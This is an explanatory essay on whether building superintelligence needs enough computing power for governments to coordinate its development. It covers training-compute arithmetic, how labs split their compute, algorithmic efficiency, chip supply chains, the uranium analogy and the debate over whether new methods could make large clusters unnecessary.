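# Does building superintelligence take so much computing power that its development can be coordinated?

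## What it takes to build a frontier AI system

Frontier AI systems are the most capable AI models of their day. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build them using very large numbers of specialised chips. The biggest data centres for these chips can draw as much electricity as a city. The hardware is costly and bulky, and few firms can make it, so some people think governments could control how fast AI advances by controlling the chips. Others reply that researchers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing power, so any such control would weaken over time.

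The dispute matters most for superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially better than the best humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. Those who want to slow or stop its development mainly worry that people might not be able to control it. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, points out that as models improved, they gained new abilities at times nobody had predicted. Pachocki thinks AI could rapidly produce many better training methods as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) will move fast enough to make the full speed-up safe. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, with little or no human involvement. Pachocki wants to avoid a version with no human oversight. So does Anthropic's chief science officer,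 Kaplan, who cites uncertainty about alignment in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The blogger thezvi goes further in *AI #197*, arguing that people should stop trying to build superintelligence because nobody has grounds to think they could align it, or a good plan for living with it if it were aligned.

### The inputs

In Pachocki's simplified recipe, a developer builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a huge body of data, then applies further techniques to draw out what the model can do. The model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. In pretraining, the computer runs through text in tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. The model predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next prediction. In reinforcement learning, which comes later,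 the model attempts tasks such as writing a program, and the software adjusts the parameters to favour the attempts that went well.

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, lists the ingredients as data, algorithms and compute (the computing power used to train or run AI). Developers scrape data from the web, pay people to write it, and generate more with other models. Experts disagree about how soon good data will run short. Researchers develop the algorithms, and AI now does some of that work. *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (Business Today, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own measurement for August, its model Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction, with people overseeing it, in about a quarter of that work. Because AI runs on chips, the need for human researchers is partly becoming a need for compute.

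Compute, meaning chips and the electricity to run them, accounts for most of the spending. The research group Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for developing models and roughly $2.7 billion on compute for running them for customers. Salaries and all other expenses made up less than a third of the total.

### Counting the operations in a training run

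A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. Engineers measure the compute used in a training run in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. For example, an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its full speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024).

For pretraining there is a handy rule of thumb:

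training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the operations the computer performs for each token. To make a prediction, it uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change requires going back through the model, which takes about twice as much computation and adds another 4. Many current models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and in those models only the active parameters count.

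By the rule, training a hypothetical model with 1 trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26, FLOP. That is just above the 10^26 FLOP threshold at which a 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, required companies to notify the government.

The imaginary run would cost about $270 million. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do almost 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining on a similar chip achieves 15% to 35% of the peak, and that an hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3.00. At 25% of the peak, the run takes about 135 million chip-hours, or eight weeks on a cluster of 100,000 chips. The $270 million figure assumes a price of $2.00 per chip-hour. It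 is a rough estimate, since the far ends of the two ranges give costs from about $145 million to $675 million.

The rule fits reinforcement learning less well, because the model has to generate long attempts at a task before it can learn from them. This hardly mattered when the European Union drafted its AI Act, because pretraining then made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count pretraining alone. Developers now rely much more on the later stages, which can also use a lot of compute, so counting only pretraining leaves out some of what makes a model capable.

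### How a lab divides its compute

Before the final training run that produces a released model, a company tries out ideas at various scales, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that final training runs took only 9.6% of it. Final runs also took a minority of compute spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, which later published their figures when they listed on the stock market. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. These percentages measure spending, and experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the actual FLOP because they keep chips less busy than final runs do.

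AI companies also use compute for inference, which means running a trained model to get answers or work from it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference for around a billion users and research and development. If final training runs still took a tenth of the research and development half, they used about a twentieth of the company's compute. This figure is rough because it combines data from two different years.

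Anthropic devotes a larger share of its compute to research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went on serving paying customers, down from as much as 44% a year earlier. The outlet estimates that at least 66% went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. That internal use can be both research and inference, as when an AI agent writes code for the next model. Business Today reported that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its main internal platform in August. In one week of July, safety work received around 6% of the compute for AI research and development.

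Final training runs are such a small part of AI development that they can shrink while a company's overall effort grows, so tracking only final runs can miss that growth. OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, but its spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

The division also matters for companies that follow the leaders. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer from publications, rumours or training on a leading model's outputs could catch up for a fraction of the cost. Denain and Wu checked whether followers put a larger share of their compute into final runs, as this would predict. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Still, the second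 lab to build a model may need much less compute than the first.

### Effective compute

A developer can make a model more capable by using more FLOP, or by getting more out of each one. Better methods, software and data do the latter, and the usual name for it is algorithmic progress. Researchers put the two together in one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

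*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) has the same structure, with an "algorithmic multiplier" that converts training FLOP into effective compute. The multiplier is measured relative to the methods of a reference year, whose efficiency is set at 1. Effective compute is the number of FLOP those methods would have needed to produce a model as good as the new one. If methods have since become six times as efficient, a run of 10^26 FLOP is worth 6 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. Because effective compute depends on how good the model is, a lab that strikes a bad balance between parameters and tokens can use a great many FLOP and gain little effective compute.

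Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. According to Epoch AI, the physical compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. These factors multiply, so at those rates effective compute grows about thirtyfold a year. If governments froze the size of training runs and methods kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would still grow sixfold a year. To hold it level, governments would have to cut the permitted FLOP to a sixth of the previous figure every year.

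Researchers also use compute to find better methods, so *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* counts the compute for experiments separately from the compute for training. Taking chips away from a lab directly reduces its compute and may also slow its discovery of better methods.

Heim and Koessler think effective compute is a better guide to a model's risks than plain FLOP, but much harder to measure. A cloud provider can work out how many operations a customer's chips performed, but to learn how efficient the customer's methods were, someone has to test the model after it has been trained.

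Recent models show that training compute can be a poor guide to capability. The largest known training run as of mid-2026, according to Epoch AI, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many with far less, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Although these releases include smaller models as well as flagships, a leading lab still trained most of its models that year with less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute each.

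### The scale in late 2026

By May 2026, developing a cutting-edge model had become "a multi-billion-dollar proposition", according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, and only five companies had been able to spend that much. This is consistent with a final training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, once the cost of the experiments behind it is included.

The largest data centre by power in November 2026 was the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts its computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 946. The city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. About one in five of these estimates is probably off by more than a factor of 1.4, so Colossus 2 could easily be the larger site. Epoch AI earlier estimated that New Carlisle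 had the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips and a capital cost of $35 billion. With that many chips, again at 25% of their peak, the imaginary run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would take eight days, so a run that size no longer needs an exceptional data centre. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin for 2028 with more than twice New Carlisle's present power.

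Sales of AI chips are still growing fast, though more slowly than in the rush after ChatGPT's release. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026, estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025, which was equivalent to about 1.7 million.

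OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. They rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. According to Epoch AI, the five biggest frontier developers together probably had access to less than half the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest serves other developers and other uses, such as recommender systems, which choose what people see online.

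### Need and agreement

No one can say with confidence how much compute superintelligence would take, since no one has built such a system. Even if it would take a lot, whether that would help governments and companies agree to hold back is a separate, political question.

If building superintelligence takes a huge amount of computing power and continues to do so, inspectors would have large sites to look for, but the United States and China would still have to want the inspections. Agreement can take a long time. BlueDot Impact notes that the Limited Test Ban Treaty, an early agreement on nuclear weapons, came in 1963, almost two decades after the first test of a bomb. The expense can also make the parties less willing to compromise. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic alone has signed compute deals worth roughly $800 billion, and a halt would put the value of that capacity in doubt.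 If the computing requirement is modest or falls quickly, limits on chips would have to tighten every year and might eventually fail, but governments could still agree to restrict something else, such as certain kinds of research or model capabilities.

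## The case that chips make AI development controllable

People who want to govern AI through chips start by asking which inputs to a frontier system a government could control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a book-length paper by nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, argued that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people. A government that tracks chips can see who is able to build what. It can also steer chips towards some projects and away from others, or stop a training run that breaks the rules. The authors did not call for a ban on superintelligence, and they disagreed about which of these powers anyone should use.

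They concentrated on training because a finished model is much harder to control. A single copy runs on relatively few chips, and if thieves steal a model or its developer publishes it, nobody can recover all the copies.

### Four properties of chips

Large clusters are hard to hide. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, a big AI cluster held tens of thousands of chips, drew tens of megawatts and sat in a building that could cover several football fields. Its owner needed permits and an industrial power supply. Sites have since grown, to about 1,000 megawatts at New Carlisle. Still, a determined government could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and satellite pictures do not show whether a data centre's chips are training a model.

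Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can keep others from using them. A developer has to own chips or rent them, and the owner can always cut off a renter. While one company is using a chip, no one else can use the same computing power. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because once they are published, anyone can easily copy them, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, a method of encryption.

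Compute is also easy to measure. Inspectors can count chips, and each model of chip has a known speed, so they can work out how long a cluster would take to complete a training run of a given size. They have no comparable way to measure talent, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may monitor or restrict researchers. But Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found in 2026 that developers rarely disclose their hardware publicly, and argued that disclosure should become the norm. An agreement would therefore have to require developers to report the hardware they use.

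Finally, very few companies can make the chips. Sastry and colleagues rated each input to AI, and the trained model that comes out, on all four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
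| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the authors' judgements, and some are debatable. For example, leading labs now keep their best methods secret, which makes algorithms somewhat more excludable than they were when researchers published them. But it is hard to find plausible ratings that put any other input ahead of compute.

Controls on chips could also leave most computing unaffected. Sastry and colleagues estimate that about 1 in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was an AI chip for data centres. They recommend excluding consumer hardware and small clusters from any controls, partly to protect privacy.

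### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Chip factories use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print with it, according to Reuters' *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* (2026). The machines produce this light by hitting microscopic droplets of tin with powerful lasers tens of thousands of times a second. Most materials absorb EUV light, so the machines direct it with very precise mirrors instead of lenses. ASML and two partners spent more than 20 years developing the light source, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*.

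ASML's most important customer for AI is the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design. TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market, which includes simple chips as well as advanced ones, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). For advanced chips alone, Sastry and colleagues put TSMC's share at about 90% in 2020, with Samsung making the rest. TSMC's lead in the most advanced chips may be shrinking slightly. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both released chips from the newest manufacturing generation, known as 2-nanometre, before TSMC did.

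An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it working. Three companies supply practically all of it. SamMobile (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (figures are rounded). TSMC packages the memory and processor together. It has raised its target for this step to 125,000 wafers a month, according to Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC.

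AI chip design is less of a monopoly than it was. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* measures sales in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. By that measure, Nvidia shipped 65.5% of the total in the last quarter of 2025. Google's share works out to about 22%, AMD and Amazon had about 5% each, and China's Huawei had 3%. But Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, all need the advanced factories that TSMC dominates, so this competition matters less for control than it might seem.

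Most of the finished chips go to a few American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator could therefore reach most of the world's AI chips through five firms, although many of those chips are used for work unrelated to frontier models.

New suppliers would need years to enter most of these markets, so a country that lost access to chips could not quickly replace them. China is trying to build its own supply and has made the most progress with older technology. By July 2026 it had begun producing its own immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV, according to Li (2026), *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* shows that the Chinese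 company CXMT raised its share of the market for DRAM, the broad class of memory that includes the high-bandwidth kind, from 4% to 10% in a year.

EUV is much further off. One Chinese start-up says its prototype light source produces a little over 15 watts, while commercial machines need roughly 500. A separate state-backed team has built a prototype machine that generates EUV light but has yet to make a working chip. The Tribune reports that the government is aiming for 2028, that people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, and that outside experts doubt China will have a commercially viable machine within a decade. The tightest bottleneck in the chip supply chain could therefore end in about four years if people close to the project are right, or last through the period in which many people expect superintelligence if the outside experts are right.

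### The comparison with uranium

Supporters of chip controls often point to nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have limited by monitoring a physical input. Sastry and colleagues compare AI and nuclear production in detail, matching a chip to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre to the whole enrichment plant. The plant takes yellowcake, a concentrate made from uranium ore, and turns it into reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, bomb material. Similarly, a data centre uses chips made from raw materials to turn data into a trained model.

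Inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material from the mine onwards, using serial numbers, remote monitoring and site visits. They pay most attention to enrichment because it largely determines how quickly a state could produce enough material for one bomb. Under an agreement on AI, inspectors could similarly track chips from the factory to the data centre. They would have fewer companies to watch, because some steps in chipmaking depend on a single firm, while each of the civilian goods that nuclear exporters control because of their military uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

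The comparison between chips and uranium fails in several places, most of which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Uranium is radioactive, so detectors can pick it up at a border, but chips give off no such signal. The degree of enrichment is a fair guide to what someone wants uranium for, while a capable AI model can serve almost any purpose. More seriously, a stolen bomb design is of little use without the material to build the bomb, whereas anyone with moderate skill and some chips can run a stolen model without having to do the expensive training. Controls on chips therefore depend on the developers' security, which nuclear inspectors had to worry about to a lesser degree.

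Another difference is that physics fixes roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as efficiency improves. Inspectors would therefore have to watch for smaller amounts of compute each year.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Sastry and colleagues accept that better methods and hardware will make controls less effective over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give the main reply to this objection in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They argue that efficiency helps the leaders as well as the followers, so the most capable systems will keep appearing first at the developers with the most compute.

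Their model has two steps. A developer's money buys a number of operations, and those operations yield a level of performance:

performance = A(H(investment))

H is the price of hardware, which falls over time, and A is the quality of the algorithms, which improves. According to Pilz and colleagues, training a model to 93% accuracy on a standard image-recognition task cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

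Improvements in efficiency have an "access effect": a fixed level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. They also have a "performance effect", because a fixed budget buys a better model. If a large company, a smaller one and an individual all have constant budgets as efficiency improves, the large company is the first to train a model with some new capability, perhaps the ability to design a pathogen. The smaller company can do so later and the individual later still, but by then the large company has a more powerful model.

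The delay depends on the gap in compute and how quickly methods become more efficient. Ho and colleagues estimate that methods become six times as efficient each year. At that rate, if everyone had access to the same methods, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would match the leader's present model in a little over two and a half years. By then the leader would also be getting a hundred times as much out of its own chips.

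Pilz and colleagues add that, in practice, the leaders have tended to raise their spending faster than everyone else and keep their discoveries to themselves, which widens the gap. The gap may narrow if a developer publishes a model's parameters or spies steal them. It may also narrow if performance hits a ceiling, as it did in reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and left the leaders little room to improve. Some dangerous abilities may not need a large model. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 operations to train, about a thousandth of the threshold in the 2023 US executive order. Sastry and colleagues concede that controls on large clusters would miss a harmful model of that size.

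For general-purpose systems, the prediction that large developers reach new capabilities first has held up well. The developer with the biggest training run does not necessarily have the best model, as the comparison between Grok 4 and Anthropic's recent models showed. But a regulator who tracked total compute use would still have been watching Anthropic, because it uses so much.

Pilz and colleagues use this to argue for a fairly modest policy, in which governments would oversee the largest developers, find out early what their models can do, and use the time before others catch up to build defences. For example, a leading lab's model might find and fix security holes before criminals can exploit them with weaker models. The plan works less well where attack is easier than defence, which may be true of biology, and it assumes that leading developers can control their own models.

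### DeepSeek's cheap model

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned through problems about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had said that training V3, the model R1 was built on, cost only about $6 million. Nvidia's share price fell by around 17%. If a Chinese company could come close to the frontier for so little, American limits on selling chips to China seemed to serve little purpose.

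Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was roughly what one should expect. Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came out about a year after comparable American models and was weaker than they were, by what Amodei generously put at about a factor of two in training cost, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not the billions that people were comparing with DeepSeek's $6 million.

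The $6 million also left out most of what DeepSeek had spent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called the figure misleading because it omitted research and experiments. Amodei cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. That would be within a factor of two or three of what the big American labs had at the time. R1 came out when the industry had only just begun to put serious compute into reinforcement learning, so several companies could get good results cheaply for a while.

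Amodei's main argument is an economic version of the performance effect. When a new method halves the cost of a given result, companies spend the same money, or more, on a smarter model, because smarter models are worth so much. Amodei expected that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely be built in 2026 or 2027. A smuggler might hide $1 billion worth of chips, but hiding $10 billion worth would be hard. Export controls could therefore determine whether China had such systems at the same time as the United States.

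Amodei runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, which is a reason for some caution, but spending since then supports his view that efficiency does not reduce the demand for chips. OpenAI's spending on research compute kept rising even when its final training run shrank. This is much weaker evidence of how many chips someone would need only to reach a particular level of capability.

### The charge that control is an illusion

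Sastry and colleagues warn that whoever can switch off the world's AI chips has a dangerous amount of power, and that hackers would want it too. Other critics reject the way governments have used the approach. The Cairo Review's mid-2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that an idea meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other misusers turned into a campaign to hold back China. According to the essay, American controls cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars and gave Chinese firms a strong reason to build their own supply chain. China's chip shortage would then ease as domestic production grew.

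So far this has happened only in part. Huawei accounted for only 3% of the computing power shipped in late 2025, and the lack of EUV machines will constrain Chinese factories for years. But China has made real progress in memory and older lithography. It is hard to say how much of this progress the controls caused, since China wanted its own chip industry anyway.

The essay's political objection seems stronger. Any worldwide limit on AI needs China's agreement, and a country that believes its rival is using safety as a pretext for trying to win will be reluctant to accept inspections. If Chinese leaders thought chips from Taiwan were bringing American companies close to a decisive advantage, they might be tempted to act against Taiwan. The Cairo Review proposes direct talks between the two governments and a revival of the international safety process that Britain began in 2023.

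The essay also calls for the whole industry to publish its models' parameters, for transparency. This would greatly weaken control through chips, because people could use a published model without having to train it. A reader can accept the essay's case for cooperation without accepting this proposal.

Amodei's essay does little to answer the worry about rivalry, because he wrote it to defend an American lead. It describes a world in which only the United States and its allies have the most powerful AI, "at least temporarily", and suggests they might make the lead last by using AI to build smarter AI. That is close to the recursive self-improvement that supporters of a ban most want to prevent.

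### A lead and a ban

The argument that efficiency also helps the leaders is a good defence of policies that aim to keep someone ahead. It does not work for a ban on superintelligence, because a ban holds the leaders at a fixed level of capability, much like what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. The leaders can no longer use better methods to move further ahead (the performance effect), but everyone else can still use them to catch up (the access effect).

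Suppose superintelligence would take a hundred times as much compute as an agreement allows anyone to use. If better methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of four each year, the rate Amodei gives, that margin would be gone in about three years and four months. A margin of ten thousand would last only twice as long. Governments that kept tightening the limit to compensate would eventually have to police the small clusters and consumer hardware that Sastry and colleagues say should be left alone.

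Pilz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about pauses, which they think can work while only a few developers are able to build the dangerous system. During a long pause, more and more people would become able to build one, and preventing them would take global coordination and strict oversight of compute. Even then, they write, full control "may remain an elusive goal". Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may determine when a capability becomes widely available, rather than whether it does. They propose that society use that time, and the more powerful models that large clusters make possible, to prepare its defences. Under a ban, defenders would not have any model above the limit.

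A few years could still make a big difference if researchers used them to learn how to align superintelligence, or if governments used them to negotiate a more durable agreement. To last much longer than that, a ban would also have to slow the discovery or spread of better methods, so some treaty proposals restrict research as well as chips.

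## The case that better algorithms will make large clusters unnecessary

Some people doubt that controls on chips could hold back superintelligence for long. They think AI needs huge clusters today only because nobody has found a better way to build it. One argument is that steady efficiency gains will eventually bring any given capability under any fixed limit on compute. Another is that somebody may discover a method so much better that the compute requirement suddenly collapses. People also point to the human brain, which is generally intelligent and runs on about 20 watts. One can accept some of these arguments without accepting them all. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes starts from the brain and expects a sudden discovery, but he has since argued that the steady gains are much smaller than people think.

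### Steady gains against a fixed limit

Suppose that training a system with some capability takes C FLOP today, that an agreement allows no run above L FLOP, and that better methods divide the requirement by r every year. The capability fits under the limit after

years = log(C ÷ L) ÷ log(r)

This number of years is finite for any C, as long as r stays above 1. If r is 6, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a capability that now takes 10^27 FLOP would fit under a limit of 10^24 in a little less than four years. If the capability now takes ten times as much compute, the wait is only about 15 months longer. So people who make this argument don't need to know how much compute superintelligence would take.

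*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls algorithmic efficiency the most widely discussed structural threat to controls on compute, and describes other ways to get more out of a small training run. A developer can let the finished model work longer on each answer, or train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Fine-tuning, which means briefly training an existing model further, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. But distillation and fine-tuning mostly spread abilities that some model already has, so they threaten limits on what today's models can do more than they threaten a ban on superintelligence.

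People usually reply that governments can keep lowering the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that an expert panel revise it regularly, and notes that the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission update the Act's thresholds without a full vote in Parliament. This could work while the limit is far above what ordinary businesses and universities use. But the panel would have to know how good the best methods were, including any that companies or governments kept secret.

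The argument also depends on r staying high. Byrnes disputes this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), though he says he has no experience training language models. He attributes most of the improvement in learning algorithms to the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. He estimates that all other changes to the core algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a tenfold gain. Engineers also make programs run faster on the same chips, but those gains are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. Much of the remaining progress came from better training data.

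Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat seven years later costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8. Excluding hardware, the gain is a hundredfold, or a little less than a doubling each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP would need more than ten years to fit under a limit of 10^24. The split is a guess, and a model as small as GPT-2 may not be representative of frontier models, but the example shows how much depends on r. A ban that lasted ten years would have achieved a great deal.

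### A method that needs few chips

Byrnes thinks that language models will never become superintelligent, however much compute developers give them, and that a different, brain-like method will eventually produce superintelligence. Language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text. He expects a brain-like system to work things out for itself, much as the program AlphaZero learned Go from scratch and became far better at it than any person.

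Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the outer part of the brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm with about 100 million repeating units. Nobody yet knows how it works. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that one brain design invented farming, science and rockets. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which researchers have yet to find.

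Byrnes guesses that the new method could train a human-level system with a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so this would be about 2 × 10^22. He thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough if it ran for many months, though he expects researchers to use about ten H100s. Ten H100s running at a quarter of their peak speed would take about three months.

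If this is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train superintelligence once the method was known, and governments would gain little from knowing where all the giant data centres were. They would also get little warning. Byrnes expects the method to look unimportant until shortly before superintelligence, and then to need between zero and 30 person-years of work to reach it. The whole change might take two years at most. In 2025 he wrote that the new method would "probably" arrive in 5 to 25 years.

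Byrnes argues that the failure to find such a method so far doesn't show that none exists, because some simple ideas take a very long time to find. For example, researchers argued for decades about how to tell causes from correlations before Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple framework. Byrnes also expects language models to help with the search only as ordinary productivity tools, like code editors. That looks doubtful now that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. If systems like Claude discover the new method, limits on large clusters could delay the discovery, even if they did little to stop people from using the method afterwards.

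The researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected in more detail in a comment on Byrnes's post. He argued that before anyone has the complete method, they will have a worse version, perhaps one that needs a thousand times as much compute as a human brain. They will probably combine it with language models and run it on the biggest clusters available. So he expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a much bigger cluster would train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He also doubts that the step from human level to far beyond it would be trivial. From AlphaZero's results, he estimates that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play at Go would take 30 to 300 times as much compute.

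If Greenblatt is right, controlling chips would work much better, because the dangerous system would first appear where inspectors could watch. A ban on large runs would also force researchers to improve the early version without seeing how well it worked at scale. But once they had improved it enough, the ban would have the problem Byrnes describes.

The history of AI offers little help in choosing between them, because most of the measured gains came within one family of methods. The last big change of family was from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer. According to Byrnes, the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the model, so the change made large clusters more worth building. Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) gives an example of a sudden drop in the hardware needed for a task. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor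 cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips. The reduction came largely from using a more suitable kind of chip, and developers soon used such chips to train much larger networks.

Byrnes thinks the small gains since the Transformer support his view. If researchers quickly get close to the best that a given approach can do, they might also perfect a new one quickly. So the same evidence weakens the argument from steady progress and makes a sudden jump a little more plausible. The evidence is weak, as he says, because it comes from a single technology.

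Researchers are looking for alternatives. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the work of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who wants models to predict a compressed, abstract version of the world instead of every word or pixel. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that a successful alternative would very likely still use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning as well. If so, it might run well on the chips that companies already have, and the companies with the most chips could be the first to get it working.

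### One human lifetime of computation

The human brain proves that a physical system can learn to reason, plan and do science without a data centre. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 5 megawatt-hours over 30 years, which the computing hardware at New Carlisle would use in less than 20 seconds. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) questions whether the brain is still more efficient than a chip when measured by energy per token of text, but the brain's total energy use is tiny either way.

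Comparing a brain with a training run requires an estimate of how many operations a computer would need to do the brain's work. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried several approaches. The approach he trusts most is to estimate the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do, which gives a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. As a check, he scaled up from parts of the brain that software can already roughly imitate, such as the visual cortex. He also calculated an upper bound from the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics.

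Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to do the brain's work, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP per second below 10%. He isn't a neuroscientist, and he warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a lifetime of learning comes to roughly

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

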